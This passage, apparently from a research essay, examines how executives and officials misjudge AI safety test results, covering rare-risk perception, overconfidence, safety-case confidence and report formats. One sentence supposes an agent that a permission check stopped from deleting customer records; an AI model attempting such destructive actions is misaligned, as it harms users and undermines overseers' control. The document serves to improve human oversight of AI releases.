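At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with an average score of 0.569. At the 99% threshold, where mistakes matter most, it came last with 0.379. GPT-4 could answer more questions than the smaller models, but people were too confident that they knew its limits. For example, Llama-2 70B, another large model, solved an economics problem and then got a basic sum wrong.

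Of these results, this one is the most relevant to the worry about safety scores, because the overconfidence did the most damage where mistakes were most serious. But it is weak evidence. At the 99% threshold, the eight models' scores on 500 sampled pairs of questions ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so chance could have affected their order. Participants also saw single answers rather than a score, and the study predates today's models.

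Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people make these mistakes partly because they expect AI to find the same things difficult as humans do. They tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics problems. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, but did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its results put its chance of success about three percentage points lower for every ten-point increase in a problem's human failure rate. They also lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem and gained more when it solved a hard one.

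This habit persisted even after a fair amount of experience. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to either a person or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. Participants then chose who should handle ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, but 34% of participants gave both to the AI, so they could expect 1.2 fewer correct answers on the ten easy problems.

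Those participants saw a named AI that typed out its answers like a chatbot. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a plain "black box", only 15% delegated everything to it, and the share who made the best choice rose from 55% to 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a system card that describes a model in human terms could encourage readers to expect it to fail the way people do.

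The same habit can make people too pessimistic. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expecting parents wrong answers from a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. All the errors were equally useless, but some were odder than others, such as answering a question about car seats with advice on baby food. After seeing the odder errors, 39% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% after the more understandable errors. An executive could reject a reliable model because of one bizarre transcript.

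*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. This is hard to reconcile with Vafa and colleagues' finding that one answer usually leaves people's estimates for other questions unchanged. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalise between fields they see as related, such as mathematics and physics, but not from mathematics to literature. If so, a high score for refusing harmful requests might wrongly reassure readers about something that sounds similar, such as whether an agent will obey its restrictions, but have little effect on how well they expect it to do arithmetic. Participants in these studies weren't judging safety, so this is also a guess.

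### When people see the errors

People care about more than the accuracy figure when they can see what went wrong. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people, acting as military operators or social media moderators, to work with an AI that picked out dangerous or harmful images. Each person saw 14 images. In most groups, the AI made one mistake, wrongly flagging a harmless image, so its accuracy was about 93%. The researchers varied how serious the mistake was and whether it came first, last or at a random point.

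Freel and colleagues found that both the severity and the timing of the AI's mistake affected how much people trusted it. The order of the results could affect trust especially in the lower-risk setting, and the researchers warn that a designer could exploit this by ending a demonstration on a success. The study had only about 23 people in each of its 16 combinations of conditions, and it did not cover dangerous images that the AI missed. But it suggests that readers would use information about severity if a report included it, which a pass rate does not.

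Technical training may help readers ask what kinds of error lie behind a score. *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) cites fieldwork in which business analysts took an AI system's accuracy score as a sign of whether it was good or bad overall, while data scientists looked for different types of error in the score. If executives read scores as the analysts did, they will not distinguish a system that sometimes replies rudely from one that sometimes deletes a database.

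A background in AI doesn't protect people from being impressed by numbers. Ehsan and colleagues showed people three robots that took the same actions but explained them differently, one by displaying the numbers behind its choices. People with and without an AI background had unwarranted faith in the numbers, and those with one were more inclined to trust them too much. The numbers were internal values the robot used to choose its next move, not accuracy scores, but the result is a reason not to assume that a technical adviser will correct an executive's mistakes.

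### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers showed executives or officials the results of a safety evaluation and measured what they concluded about a release. The closest studies tested members of the public, or used scientific findings or systems that made predictions about rain and loans. It is therefore an open question whether the people who approve AI systems infer too much reliability from a high average score.

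A direct test could be simple. Researchers could describe the model in the running example to three groups of officials, telling the first that it passed 99.9% of its tests, the second that it failed on two of 2,000 prompts, and the third that it would probably fail about 5,000 times a month. They could then ask each official how many failures to expect, whether to approve the release, and what else they would want to know before deciding. An official in the first group who immediately asked how many conversations the model would handle would be unlikely to be misled by the percentage.

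## How people judge rare and repeated risks

An executive who approves a model's release has often been using it for weeks, and so knows about its failures both from a report and from using it. Experiments suggest that people who read that an outcome has a small probability tend to give it too much weight when they choose, as prospect theory predicts, while people who learn about it from their own experience tend to give it too little.

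### Reading the odds or sampling them

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues had 100 students in Haifa choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, and each press drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

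One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse because it loses 3.2 points on average. Only 36% of the students who read the odds took it, compared with 72% of those who had sampled. The samplers also neglected rare prizes, so they weren't simply being optimistic. When the choice was between a certain 3 points and a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of the readers but only 20% of the samplers chose the gamble. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, although each version of a problem had only 25 participants.

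The samplers stopped early, after a median of 15 presses across the two buttons. In a short run of draws, a rare outcome usually turns up less often than its probability implies, as it did for 78% of the samplers. Of the 25 samplers offered a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32, 12 saw the loss in less than 10% of their draws. All 12 took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

The effect is smaller in the research as a whole. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average difference of 9.7 points. The difference was about 20 points when one option was certain and the other risky, and much smaller when both were risky. The 20-point figure suits a release decision if the executive sees holding the model back as safe. If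 the executive sees holding it back as risky too, because a competitor may get ahead, the smaller figure is the better fit.

Small samples were the main cause here as well. In 36% of the trials where people chose when to stop sampling, they never saw at least one possible outcome. Researchers disagree about whether anything else contributes. Wulff and colleagues found that a difference remained even when the outcomes people sampled closely matched the true probabilities. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues (2016) found in *The reversed description-experience gap* that the difference reversed once they controlled for biases in the samples. This dispute matters less for very rare failures, because most people's samples won't contain any.

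### An executive who uses the model every day

Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 conversations, as in the running example, and an executive has used it 200 times. The chance that the executive has seen no failure is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

If an AI system fails in 0.1% of conversations and 50 managers at a company each have 200 conversations with it, about 41 of them will see no failures. Another eight will see one, a rate of 0.5%, which is five times the true rate. The managers' observations are right on average, but nearly everyone's own experience is misleading, and usually too reassuring. An executive who has ten conversations each working day would need well over a year to have a 95% chance of seeing an ordinary failure. Two hundred conversations without a failure provide almost no evidence about a severe failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

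The executive has also read the report, so the question is whether the report or personal experience has more influence on the executive's judgment. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine, where parents can read that up to one child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about one in 14,000 has a seizure. Doctors know the same statistics but have also vaccinated many children without seeing either, and Hertwig and colleagues suggest this is one reason doctors and parents disagree. They offer the example as an illustration and didn't test it. In this comparison, the executive is like the doctors, and an official who has only read the system card is like the parents.

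People who are told the odds and also see outcomes tend to rely increasingly on the outcomes. When they know the odds and choose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a one in 20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the certain loss at first but switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback. Similarly, in the dating study described earlier, seeing how well the model had done cancelled out the effect of its stated accuracy.

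Experience with a risk can make people more cautious as well as more complacent. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, contrast South Koreans' calm about North Korean missile tests, of which there had been 147 by March 2020, with the country's forceful response to COVID-19. Many observers attributed that response to the 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, which the authorities had handled badly. The few managers who have seen the model fail may likewise be more cautious than the failure rate justifies. A head of customer support, who hears mainly about conversations that went wrong, has a sample biased in the opposite direction from the executive's.

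The rare outcomes in these experiments were also much more likely than the failures in a safety report. The rarest outcome in the Haifa study had a probability of 2.5%. For probabilities of 5% or less, Hertwig and Wulff report an average difference of 13.3 points between people who sampled and people who read the odds. It isn't clear how far this result extends to a rate of one in a million, which an executive could read about but would almost certainly never experience.

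### Small risks that add up

People can understand a failure rate and still misjudge the risk over many uses. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) argued in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that a single car trip is so safe that a driver may see no reason to wear a seat belt, even though the risk adds up over a lifetime of trips. People shown the risk of injury or death over a lifetime of driving were more favourable to seat belts than people shown the risk of one trip.

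*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT) on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision Making* (Parmar and Thomas, 2020) gives the chance of injury as one in 10,000 for each drive and one in three over a lifetime. These figures are inconsistent, which shows how hard it is to judge accumulated risk without calculating it. Two drives a day for 55 years is about 40,000 drives, so a risk of one in 10,000 per drive would make the lifetime risk 98%. A risk of one in 100,000 would make it 33%, so the figure for a single drive is probably ten times too high.

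Parmar and Thomas say people usually underestimate repeated risks because they concentrate on the small risk of each occasion and on the many occasions that passed safely. People who do try to combine the risks often use shortcuts such as adding them up, which works well when the total risk is small. With a failure rate of one in 1,000, adding gives a 20% chance of at least one failure in 200 conversations, close to the correct 18%. At 1,000 conversations it gives 100% instead of 63%, and beyond that it gives probabilities above 100%. But even these answers would serve an executive better than treating the risk of a month's use as the risk of a single conversation.

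The wording of the question also matters. According to Parmar and Thomas, Doyle (1997) found that people understood cumulative risk better as the chance that an event will happen at least once than as the chance that it will never happen, although both descriptions contain the same information. Parmar and Thomas doubt that people can estimate such risks accurately without help. In their experiment, people planning a simulated flight around storms made better decisions when a computer calculated the risk of the whole route.

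People underestimate the total risk on average, but their estimates differ widely. In a study of flood risk, *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, De La Maza and colleagues (2019) traced the average underestimate to one group that severely underestimated the risk, while others moderately overestimated it. A company therefore can't correct the error by telling everyone to raise their estimates, because that would make the overestimates worse.

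People can also misjudge a risk that has many possible causes instead of many occasions. They judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each path to it, which psychologists call the Unlikelihood Effect. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small subset of people, who gave extremely low estimates, accounted for much of the effect. Suppose a safety report lists 50 independent kinds of severe failure and gives each a 0.1% chance of occurring in the first month. The chance of at least one is nearly 5%, but some readers may see a page of tiny numbers and assume the total is tiny too.

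These studies mostly concern one person who faces the same risk repeatedly, whereas the 5 million conversations in the running example happen to other people. The executive might find those conversations harder to imagine than a lifetime of driving. But someone who runs a large service is used to converting refund or complaint rates into monthly totals, and may do the same for failure rates without being asked.

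### Treated as zero, or as far too much

When a probability is very small, people sometimes stop weighing the risk and just decide whether to worry about it. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) studied this in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, where participants bid for insurance against an unlikely loss of money. Most bid either nothing or far more than the loss would cost them on average.

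*High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026), a review of disaster research, describes the same split: people either overestimate how often such events happen or dismiss them entirely. The cautious reaction can be strong. Patients in a Boston emergency department considered a heart test that used a small amount of radioactivity and carried about as much risk as driving 150 miles, and between 40% and 60% of them would have refused it.

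An average of such readers' estimates would be misleading. Suppose a severe failure has a probability of one in a million, and half of a company's board treats that probability as zero while the other half treats it as one in 10,000. The board's average estimate is 50 times too high. A researcher who saw only that average would conclude that the board was too cautious, although half its members were ignoring the risk.

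The exact number may also make little difference to either group. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave different participants different probabilities of a fatal accident at a chemical plant, ranging from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million. People judged the plant about equally risky in each case. They distinguished between the probabilities only when they had detailed comparisons with more familiar risks. In the running example, the same range runs from 50 severe failures a month to one every two months, a difference that would probably determine whether the model was withdrawn or kept.

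*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about a large forecasting tournament, says that people ignore very unlikely events in most situations but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. It calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the physicist associated with the idea that measuring something can disturb it. If this is right, a survey of executives will tend to overstate how seriously they take rare failures in their ordinary decisions, because the survey draws attention to those failures.

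### Asking for a tiny probability

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that tournament, also surveyed 912 college graduates about the chance that humanity would die out by 2100. Their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave the odds of some unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (one in 300,000) or a newborn becoming US president (one in 10 million), and then asked for answers in the form "one in X". The median answer was one in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than in the first survey. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to one in 30 million.

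The follow-up changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so it can't show which change made the difference. People may think of percentages as running from 1 to 99, which would push the first answer up, and the examples may have pulled the second one down. Either way, most respondents can't have had a firm estimate before they were asked. They also had no data, whereas an executive with a test report has some. But the report gives little information about failures too rare to have appeared in the test, so an executive's guess about those might be just as unstable.

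Practised forecasters do better than the public on ordinary questions, but there is little evidence about how well they judge probabilities near zero. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports that forecasters were very well calibrated overall on events with a fixed date, although their estimates leaned slightly towards 50%. It conjectures that their low probabilities are generally too high. Raising an estimate from 1% to 2% would hardly show on a calibration graph, but it would double the expected number of failures.

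Forecasters in the tournament also erred in the opposite direction, underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions since settled. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. They gave probabilities of between 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that language models achieved on three other tests.

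One surprise at 2.3% proves little, because someone who correctly gives 2.3% to each of 30 independent events has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one happen. Four surprises in the same direction are better evidence that forecasters shared a mistake about the pace of AI progress. They don't show that forecasters underestimate rare events in general. The forecasters thought these events were rarer than they were, which is a different error from giving too little weight to a known probability.

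Common scoring methods are little help in identifying who forecasts very small probabilities well. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical contest with 50 questions that are close to coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% probability. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the coin tosses gets a better score, about 0.1.

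For an event with a true probability of one in 1,000, the score hardly distinguishes a correct forecast from a forecast of 0%. Someone who says 0.1% every time can expect a score of 0.000999, and someone who says 0% can expect 0.001. Under a logarithmic score, like the one used to test OpenAI's forecasts, the second forecaster would receive an infinite penalty the first time the event happened, but that might take a very long contest. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 forecasts of 0.1%, none of which came true, to show that such events are that rare, so a tournament with 38 settled questions is far too small.

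### When people guess too high

There is strong evidence that people can greatly overestimate rare risks. *What do we know about communicating risk?* (Moore, Derry and colleagues, 2008) reviews research in which Americans estimated how many people die of various causes. Their estimates were almost 100 times too high for causes that kill fewer than ten people a year, such as fireworks and botulism, and almost ten times too low for the most common causes, such as heart disease. They were about right for causes that kill roughly 1,000 people a year.

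The true numbers ranged from about ten to 700,000, a 70,000-fold difference, but the participants' estimates differed only about 70-fold. The participants had to guess because they hadn't been told the figures, so the result applies better to an executive who has heard that severe failures are possible than to one who has read the measured rate.

Words have a similar effect. European guidelines on medicines call a side effect "very rare" if it affects fewer than one patient in 10,000. Moore and colleagues report that people in four studies, with more than 750 participants, overestimated the frequency behind that term at least 400-fold, which would put their estimates at 4% or more. Anthropic's "very rare" is stricter and means fewer than one completion in 100,000. If readers of system cards respond the same way, the term will alarm them more than the number would.

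However, a reader who overestimates the failure rate can still expect too few failures if they forget how many conversations there will be. Most of the evidence that people overestimate rare risks concerns the probability of a single event, while the evidence that they underestimate them mostly concerns experience and repetition, so the findings conflict less than they seem to.

The table sets out which error to expect from readers of a safety report.

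| What the reader has to go on | Likely error | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A stated small probability and no experience | Too much weight in a single choice | Many experiments, mostly with gambles |
| Weeks of use without a failure | Too little weight | Many experiments, and follows from the arithmetic for very rare failures |
| A rate per conversation, with no monthly total | Too few failures expected, severely so by some people | Several studies of accidents and natural hazards |
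| A phrase such as "very rare" | Too high a rate | Consistent, but from medicine |
| A very small number with nothing to compare it to | Zero for some readers, far too much for others | Insurance experiments and reviews |
| A direct question about the chance of a rare disaster | Too high when the answer is a percentage, far lower as "one in X" with examples | One large survey comparison |

Several rows can apply to the same person. An official who has never used the model may worry too much about a single conversation after reading that one in a million ends in a severe failure, while an executive who has used it every day without trouble may worry too little. Either may fail to realize that this rate means five severe failures a month.

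## How officials and executives weigh uncertain evidence

Most of the experiments on rare and repeated risks tested students, patients or other members of the public. Research on security officials, development staff, climate negotiators and managers gives little reason to expect that people who assess uncertain evidence professionally do better, even though they get more practice and their mistakes have more serious consequences. None of these studies involved decisions about AI.

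### Security officials who were too sure

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. About three quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. While attending military colleges, each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

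When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Even when they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The table compares them with 775 online workers who took one of the same surveys, and with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. The volunteers answered different questions, which makes that comparison rough.

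| Stated chance | True for officials | True for online workers | True for tournament volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, so they knew something, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

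The officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The average answers to such a pair should add up to about 100%, but across 280 pairs they added up to 110%. Safety reports usually make a single claim, such as that a model is safe enough to release. Officials may find that claim too plausible, and might do the same with the opposite claim if they were shown it instead.

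Brief training improved officials' accuracy. In some of the surveys, 689 officials spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been, while 643 others did not. The trained group had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation. Nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. The trained officials still did worse on average than someone who always answered 50%. Because each official took only one survey, nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

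When officials think something is unlikely, Friedman advises them to put its chance closer to 40% than to 10%. This may be good advice for a statement they can't check, but not for a failure with a measured rate. An official who turned one in a million into 40% would overestimate the risk by a factor of 400,000. The advice applies better to questions that a test leaves open, such as whether its prompts resemble real use.

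These were also quick survey answers with nothing at stake. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that the analysts were not confident enough. So careful professional work can remove or even reverse overconfidence.

### Good news and wide error bars

Officials also have to revise their beliefs when new results arrive. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied how people do this with evidence about aid programmes. They recruited 400 participants, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level government staff. The rest were aid-agency staff and researchers, in roughly equal numbers.

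Participants estimated how much a hypothetical programme, such as school meals, would raise school enrolment, by spreading probability over a range of possible effects. They then saw the results of two studies, which were randomly better or worse than they had expected and had narrow error bars, wide error bars or none. Afterwards they estimated the effect again. Vivalt and Coville measured how far each person moved towards the new results with a number k:

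new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

A person who ignores the result has a k of 0, and one who adopts it completely has a k of 1. Bayes' theorem gives the correct value,

k = variance of the old belief / (variance of the old belief + variance of the result)

Suppose someone's belief has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Then k should be 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 if the result has a standard deviation of 1 point, but only 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 if the result has a standard deviation of 4 points.

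Participants changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad. The difference in k was about 0.17, but it shrank to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only values of k between 0 and 1. Only 55% of values fell in that range, which suggests that many people found the task confusing. If the larger difference carried over to AI, an official who moved halfway toward bad news would move about two-thirds of the way toward good news. Starting from an estimate of 5,000 failures a month, the official would raise it by 1,000 after a test result of 7,000 but lower it by about 1,340 after a result of 3,000.

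Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the error bars, though only one of three statistical tests clearly showed this. The three professional groups did not differ significantly in either bias. In a simulation with both biases, a typical participant who saw six new studies ended up with an estimate about 9% too high and a 95% interval 31% too narrow.

People who misjudge uncertainty may still dislike it. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choice, picked at random, would take effect. Wider error bars on the cash-transfer results reduced that programme's share by 8.4 percentage points, while lowering the estimated effects by one point reduced it by 7.1 percentage points.

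The researchers then tested whether online workers find sample sizes easier to use than confidence intervals. The workers could pay for a study's result to improve their own guess. Someone who followed Bayes' theorem would have paid eight times as much for the most precise result as for the least precise. The workers paid 1.3 times as much when they saw confidence intervals and 1.8 times as much when they saw the equivalent sample sizes. They also paid more for a 99% interval than for the 95% interval from the same data, although the two contain the same information. The workers' stronger response to sample sizes is a reason to print "2 failures in 2,000 prompts" next to an interval, but they weren't officials.

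### Negotiators who kept their opinions

For *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, more than half of them active negotiators. Each gave probabilities for four ranges of global warming by 2100. They then saw projections from 30 climate models for one emissions path and gave probabilities for that path.

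About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' projections almost exactly, and 18% didn't change their answers. Overall, their answers stayed closer to their earlier beliefs than to the projections. That may be reasonable, since someone who knows the models' weaknesses has grounds for discounting their projections. But negotiators' answers stayed further from the projections than other policymakers' did, and Bosetti and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to depart from their country's negotiating position.

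The researchers presented the projections in three ways. One group saw the mean and a box that covered the middle 90% of projections. A second group also saw a dot for each model outside the box, and a third saw a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw every model were more likely to move towards the projections in three of the four temperature ranges, but not for warming above 4 °C. This is discouraging for safety reports, because readers most need to take in the worst outcomes.

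Bosetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with European MBA students who had prepared for months for a mock climate negotiation. The students started from similar beliefs and moved further towards the projections, but the format had no significant effect on them. The paper gives the number of students as 140 in one place and 113 in another. The experiment could have missed a real effect because the sample was smaller and the students had less room left to move towards the projections. Still, testing the three formats only on students would have given a designer no reason to choose the one that worked best in Paris.

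Bosetti and colleagues conclude that designers should test displays on the people who will use them. For a safety report, those people are executives and officials. A format that works well for online volunteers, or for the developer's own engineers, might not help a regulator.

The negotiators, if anything, changed their views too little, while Vivalt and Coville's participants gave imprecise results too much weight. This may be because the participants were judging hypothetical aid programmes, whereas the negotiators had firm views and a position to defend. If so, an official new to a model may read too much into a small test, and one who has already argued for or against its release may hardly react to a large one.

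### Managers and the worst case

March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, reviewed earlier research on executives and concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to probability estimates. Performance targets strongly affected managers' decisions, and managers distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling. Christoffersen, Holzmeister and Plenborg (2023), in *What Is Risk to Managers?*, report that this research included interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives. When assessing an uncertain prospect, 80% of them asked about the worst outcome or the maximum loss. Most managers in this research thought someone should put a number on risk, but said they wouldn't assess it that way themselves.

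Christoffersen and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment. They asked 4,287 managers of small and medium-sized Danish companies to rate the risk of a hypothetical investment on a scale from 1 to 7. Each investment had a worst, middle and best case, and the amounts and probabilities varied at random. Managers rated an investment as riskier when the worst case was more likely or more severe, or when the investment was larger.

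However, the managers seemed to consider the likelihood and size of a loss separately. Suppose the chance of a loss rises from 10% to 20%. The expected loss goes up by €30,000 if the possible loss is €300,000, and by €90,000 if it is €900,000, so someone who thinks in expected losses will worry more about the increase in the second case. Christoffersen and colleagues found no sign that the managers did so.

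The worst cases in this experiment had probabilities between 5% and 55%, so it can't show how managers treat a failure that happens once in a million conversations. If they also fail to multiply the loss by its probability for such rare failures, a vivid description of a deleted database could influence them more than the rate printed beside it.

Descriptions of incidents can also falsely reassure people. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* reports that people who learned of a near-miss then chose a riskier option. The risk felt lower to them, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. An executive who reads that a permission check stopped an agent from deleting customer records may likewise feel that the system is safe, even though the incident is also evidence that the agent attempts harmful actions.

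### Seven parts at 99.3%

An executive who approves a model usually relies on a chain of claims, each of them uncertain. A safety case sets out such a chain as a structured argument, with evidence, for a conclusion such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how confident anyone can be in such a conclusion.

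They took a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, which argues that people would detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This part has seven components: three claims that rest on evidence, and four supporting claims that justify the reasoning. If all seven must hold and they are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the seven confidences. For 95% confidence in the whole, each component therefore needs a confidence p such that

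p⁷ = 0.95

p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

If confidence in each component were 95%, confidence in the whole would be 70%. The paper's illustrative figures for the components range from 60% to 90%, which puts confidence in the whole at about 17%. A complete safety case has many more components, and with 50, each would need 99.9% confidence.

Multiplying the confidence in each component can give too pessimistic a result, because doubts often have a common cause. If the seven components were either all sound or all unsound, 95% confidence in each would give 95% confidence in the whole. Barrett and colleagues also calculate a cautious lower limit by subtracting every component's doubt from 100%, which here gives 100% − 7 × 5% = 65%. They say that this limit assumes independence, but it holds without it. Confidence can also rise if a developer has several arguments for the same claim. Two independent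 arguments that each have an 80% chance of being sound give a 96% chance that at least one is.

Even so, 99.3% is a very demanding standard for expert judgment. Friedman's officials fell far short of it when they felt completely certain. Specialists assessing evidence in their own field should do better than officials answering a general survey, but they would have to do much better to meet that standard.

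The test in the running example also depends on several claims. By the rule of three, 2,000 prompts without a severe failure put the rate of such failures below 0.15%. This bound assumes that the prompts resemble real conversations, that they are independent, that the grader catches severe failures, that the product has the same settings as the tested model, that the model behaves in use as it did in the test, and that people won't start using it differently. If an official is 95% sure of each condition, and the conditions are independent of one another, the chance that all six hold is about 74%. If one of them fails, the model may still be safe, but the test no longer supports the bound.

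Confidence in a claim is different from the failure rate in the claim. Barrett and colleagues illustrate confidence with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose past predictions of sun came true 19 times out of 20. The forecast is "sunny", and the 95% describes how often such forecasts have been right. A developer can also be more confident in a weaker claim, such as "fewer than 100 severe failures a year" rather than "none". An executive who sees "95% confidence" therefore needs to know which claim it refers to.

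### Advice for presenting confidence to executives

Barrett and colleagues recommend pictures over text because many decision makers have little technical training. They prefer a single diagram that separately rates the quality of the evidence and of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and the numerical confidence. The diagram could then show strong evidence beside low numerical confidence, which should prompt the executive to ask why. A high rating for agreement would require a thorough review by outsiders with different incentives, such as regulators.

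The evaluator can add a statement to the diagram saying what they judge to be true, which doubts they explored and what evidence would prove them wrong. Barrett and colleagues also want developers to define "unacceptable risk", for example as more than a stated probability of losing a stated sum of money or number of lives. They prefer a curve showing how likely different amounts of harm are to a statement like "There is a 10% risk of X", but they could not produce such a curve in their own analysis.

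Barrett and colleagues also advise developers to state the chance that harm will happen instead of the chance that it won't. Patients are more willing to accept a drug when they hear that 90% of people have no side effects than when they hear that 10% do. In the running example, developers would write "fails in one conversation in 1,000" instead of "passes 99.9%". The negative wording is meant to discourage risk-taking, so it isn't neutral. A report could give both versions so that the wording has less influence on the decision.

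All this advice draws on research in other fields, and Barrett and colleagues did not test their diagram on executives. They recommend running randomised trials with different groups of readers and keeping a display's designers out of the feedback rounds.

### Readers who want to release

A report that gives both the 99.9% success rate and the 5,000 failures a month helps an executive who wants to know the risk, but one who has already decided to release the model can still quote only the success rate to the board.

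Rasmusen (1992) notes that people in a company may overestimate the value of new projects because they earn more when the company adopts them. Their superiors may then demand stronger evidence to correct for the exaggeration. Formal procedures may not solve the problem. According to Risk Management Magazine's *The True Character of Risk* (2016), risk management fails mostly because of human factors, such as overconfidence and group dynamics, that procedures can't overcome.

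Officials can have the opposite incentive. A regulator who expects to be blamed for approving a harmful model, but not for delaying a useful one, may prefer the most alarming figure in the report. It is harder for officials or executives to choose a convenient number if they have to write down, before the test, how many severe failures a year would be too many.

Barrett and colleagues consider a similar problem after release, when pressure to keep a system online leads people to ignore the shutdown procedure. They suggest having an independent authority oversee shutdown decisions. This would also suit the decision to release, because someone who gains nothing from the release has no reason to look for the most reassuring number.

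## Report formats compared on the same results

An executive who wants the most reassuring number can only pick from those in the report, so evaluators can influence the decision by choosing the format. They could report the results of the running example in at least seven formats without stating anything false.

To compare the formats, suppose staff needed one hour to repair the damage from one of the two failures and five hours for the other, and that the company calls a failure severe if repairs take at least 20 hours.

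### Percentages, counts and rates

The first three versions look like this:

- Pass rate: "The model passed 99.9% of its safety tests."
- Failure count with upper bound: "The model failed on 2 of 2,000 prompts. The true failure rate could be as high as 0.36%. Neither failure was severe, but the true rate of severe failures could be as high as 0.15%."
- Rate: "Expect 100 failures per 100,000 conversations (95% range: 12 to 360)."

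A reader can work out from the pass rate that the model failed on 0.1% of prompts, but not whether there were 2,000 prompts or 2 million, how bad the failures were, or how many conversations the model will handle. The reader may not even know what the 99.9% is a percentage of. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a consensus paper on explaining medical risks, describes a doctor who tells patients that the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The doctor means 30–50% of patients, but some patients think it means 30% of their own sexual encounters. A hospital manager could make the reverse mistake and read 99.9% as the share of patients who will never meet a failure, when about 5% of patients will meet at least one if each has 50 conversations with the model.

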